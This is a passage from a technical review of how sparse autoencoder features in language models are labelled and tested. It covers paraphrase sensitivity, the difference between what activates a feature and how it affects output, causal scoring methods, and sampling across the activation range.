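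Haider and colleagues also report that masking a range within a sparse autoencoder feature damaged other concepts less than masking the whole feature. This suggests that at least some features still mix concepts, although features have clearly reduced the problem.

### Features that disappear when the wording changes

A feature can also be inactive when its label says it should be active, and looking at top examples cannot reveal this, because every one of them activates the feature. In 2025, Tian and colleagues proposed a measure called feature sensitivity, the probability that a feature stays active when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning:

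$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\;\mathbb{P}_{x'\sim \mathrm{Para}(x)}\big[A_i(x')=1\big].$$

Here $A_i(x) = 1$ means that feature $i$ is active on text $x$, and $\mathrm{Para}(x)$ is the set of paraphrases of $x$.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied this to a common type of sparse autoencoder that keeps only the $k$ most active features for each token. They trained versions on GPT-2 and compared rare features, active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, with common ones. The average sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.645 when 32 features could be active at once to 0.591 with 64 and 0.497 with 128, although the autoencoder rebuilt the layer's activity more accurately. Common features stayed above 0.95 in the settings for which the paper gives figures.

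Most of the features lost in the paraphrase had been barely above the cutoff. Among active features closest to the cutoff, 94% disappeared, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it. A larger $k$ puts the cutoff where many features have similar values, so a small change in wording can reorder them.

A rare feature with a sensitivity of 0.5 fails to activate on half the paraphrases of texts that activate it. Someone using it to monitor a model could not safely conclude that a subject was absent just because the feature was inactive. Some features may properly respond to wording, though, and their activation should change when the wording does. Huang and colleagues raised the sensitivity of rare features by almost nine percentage points by adding a training objective that kept a text's active features ranked above their competitors in its paraphrase.

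### What a feature does to the output

A correct account of what activates a feature does not establish how the feature affects the model's output. Top Impact, described earlier for vision networks, measures how the size of a unit's effect is distributed across inputs, but not what kind of effect the unit has.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, had an AI agent write two descriptions of each feature it studied in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One description was based on texts that activated the feature, and the other on tokens that became more likely when the agent changed the feature's activation. Both descriptions passed the researchers' tests for 215 features, and for 70.7% of these the two descriptions had different meanings.

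Most of the differences were understandable. One feature responded to tourism and promoted places such as Malibu and Kauai. Another responded to "alone" and promoted "horrible" and "cruel". A language model predicts what comes next from what it has read, so a feature that merely repeated its input would often be of little use. But Liu and colleagues found no clear connection in 7% of the features, including one that responded to "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst". They sorted the pairs with a language model's help and reviewed the results themselves, so the exact percentages depend on how similar two meanings must be to count as the same.

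Similarly, the features most closely associated with a behaviour are not necessarily the ones that cause it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a model completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 35%. Removing the feature that a discovery method ranked first hardly changed this, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40%.

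Guo and colleagues chose that example after seeing the results, but they also compared two ways of predicting the effect of an intervention across four combinations of model and autoencoder. One extrapolates from how the output varies with a feature's activation across ordinary prompts. The other uses the gradient, the rate at which the output would change if someone nudged the activity slightly:

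$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)\big],$$

where $H$ is the model's activity, $\Delta(H)$ is the change that the intervention makes, and $\nabla F$ is the gradient of the output. When they removed single features, gradient predictions got the direction of the effect right in 91–97% of cases, while extrapolation did so in only 17–35%.

They also proved that better analysis of ordinary activations cannot, in general, fix the problem. Running prompts reveals how the output depends on activity only along the directions in which that activity varies. Two networks could match on every prompt and still respond differently when someone pushes their activity in a new direction. Top examples are also observations of ordinary activity, so the same limit applies to them.

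### When is a name from top examples good enough?

Labeling features from their top examples is cheap. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that it could label 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300 using Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At that price, less than a tenth of a cent per label, the collection will still help a researcher decide which features to examine even if many labels are wrong. If a feature has the same meaning at every activation strength, its top examples are the clearest cases of that meaning, and a label based on them can be right.

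Researchers disagree about whether sparse autoencoder features keep one meaning across their whole range often enough to justify using only the top examples. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* suggests that methods based on top inputs may suit these features better than ordinary units, because the features are closer to having one meaning. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, start from the same idea but recommend the opposite. They think top examples are a sensible choice for ordinary units, whose activations are often noisy, but they sample a feature's whole range to capture the broader concept behind it. The results for weak activations support sampling the whole range, because top examples alone can't show which features have one meaning throughout.

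Sampling across the range takes some care because weak activations vastly outnumber strong ones. Golimblevskaia and colleagues divide the activations into 20 bins and draw 100 examples, weighting each activation by $1/n^{0.9}$, where $n$ is the number of activations in its bin. With this weighting, a bin of 10,000 activations supplies only about 1.6 times as many examples as a bin of 100.

A sample like this is good for writing a label but gives a distorted picture of how often the label is right. To correct this, a researcher can measure the label's accuracy $m_b$ in each bin and weight it by $\pi_b$, the bin's share of the feature's natural activations:

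$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_b \pi_b\, m_b.$$

For the imaginary unit that responds to songs and dates, the explanation "questions about songs" is right for all the strong activations and none of the moderate ones. Its accuracy is 50% if the two groups are sampled equally, 10% if they are weighted by how often each occurs, and 22% if they are weighted by total activation. The 22% figure is more useful if the unit's effect on the output is proportional to its activation.

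Texts that do not activate a feature are needed to catch labels that are too broad. One score used on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels, already combines such texts with texts from different parts of the activation range. Near misses, such as a question about a film for the label "questions about songs", are a harder test than random texts. Liu and colleagues had a language model write prompts that fitted the label and others that fell just outside it. A label passed only if at least 80% of the fitting prompts activated the feature and at least 80% of the near misses did not. Adding paraphrases would show whether the feature is missing cases, and repeating the test on a different collection of texts would guard against the BERT illusion.

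The last step is to change the feature's activation, at weak and moderate strengths as well as near the maximum, and see how the output changes. Bills and colleagues proposed the strictest version, which replaces the unit's real activations with those predicted from its explanation and measures the change in next-token probabilities. Oikarinen and Weng's test on vision networks makes the same replacement but measures the change in loss.

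Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation because this test was expensive. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that running it for 100,000 features on a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost at least $12,500. Testing one feature is much cheaper, and gradients can help choose which ones to test. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that scoring explanations by the effects of intervening on a feature accounted for some features that activation-based methods had failed to explain.
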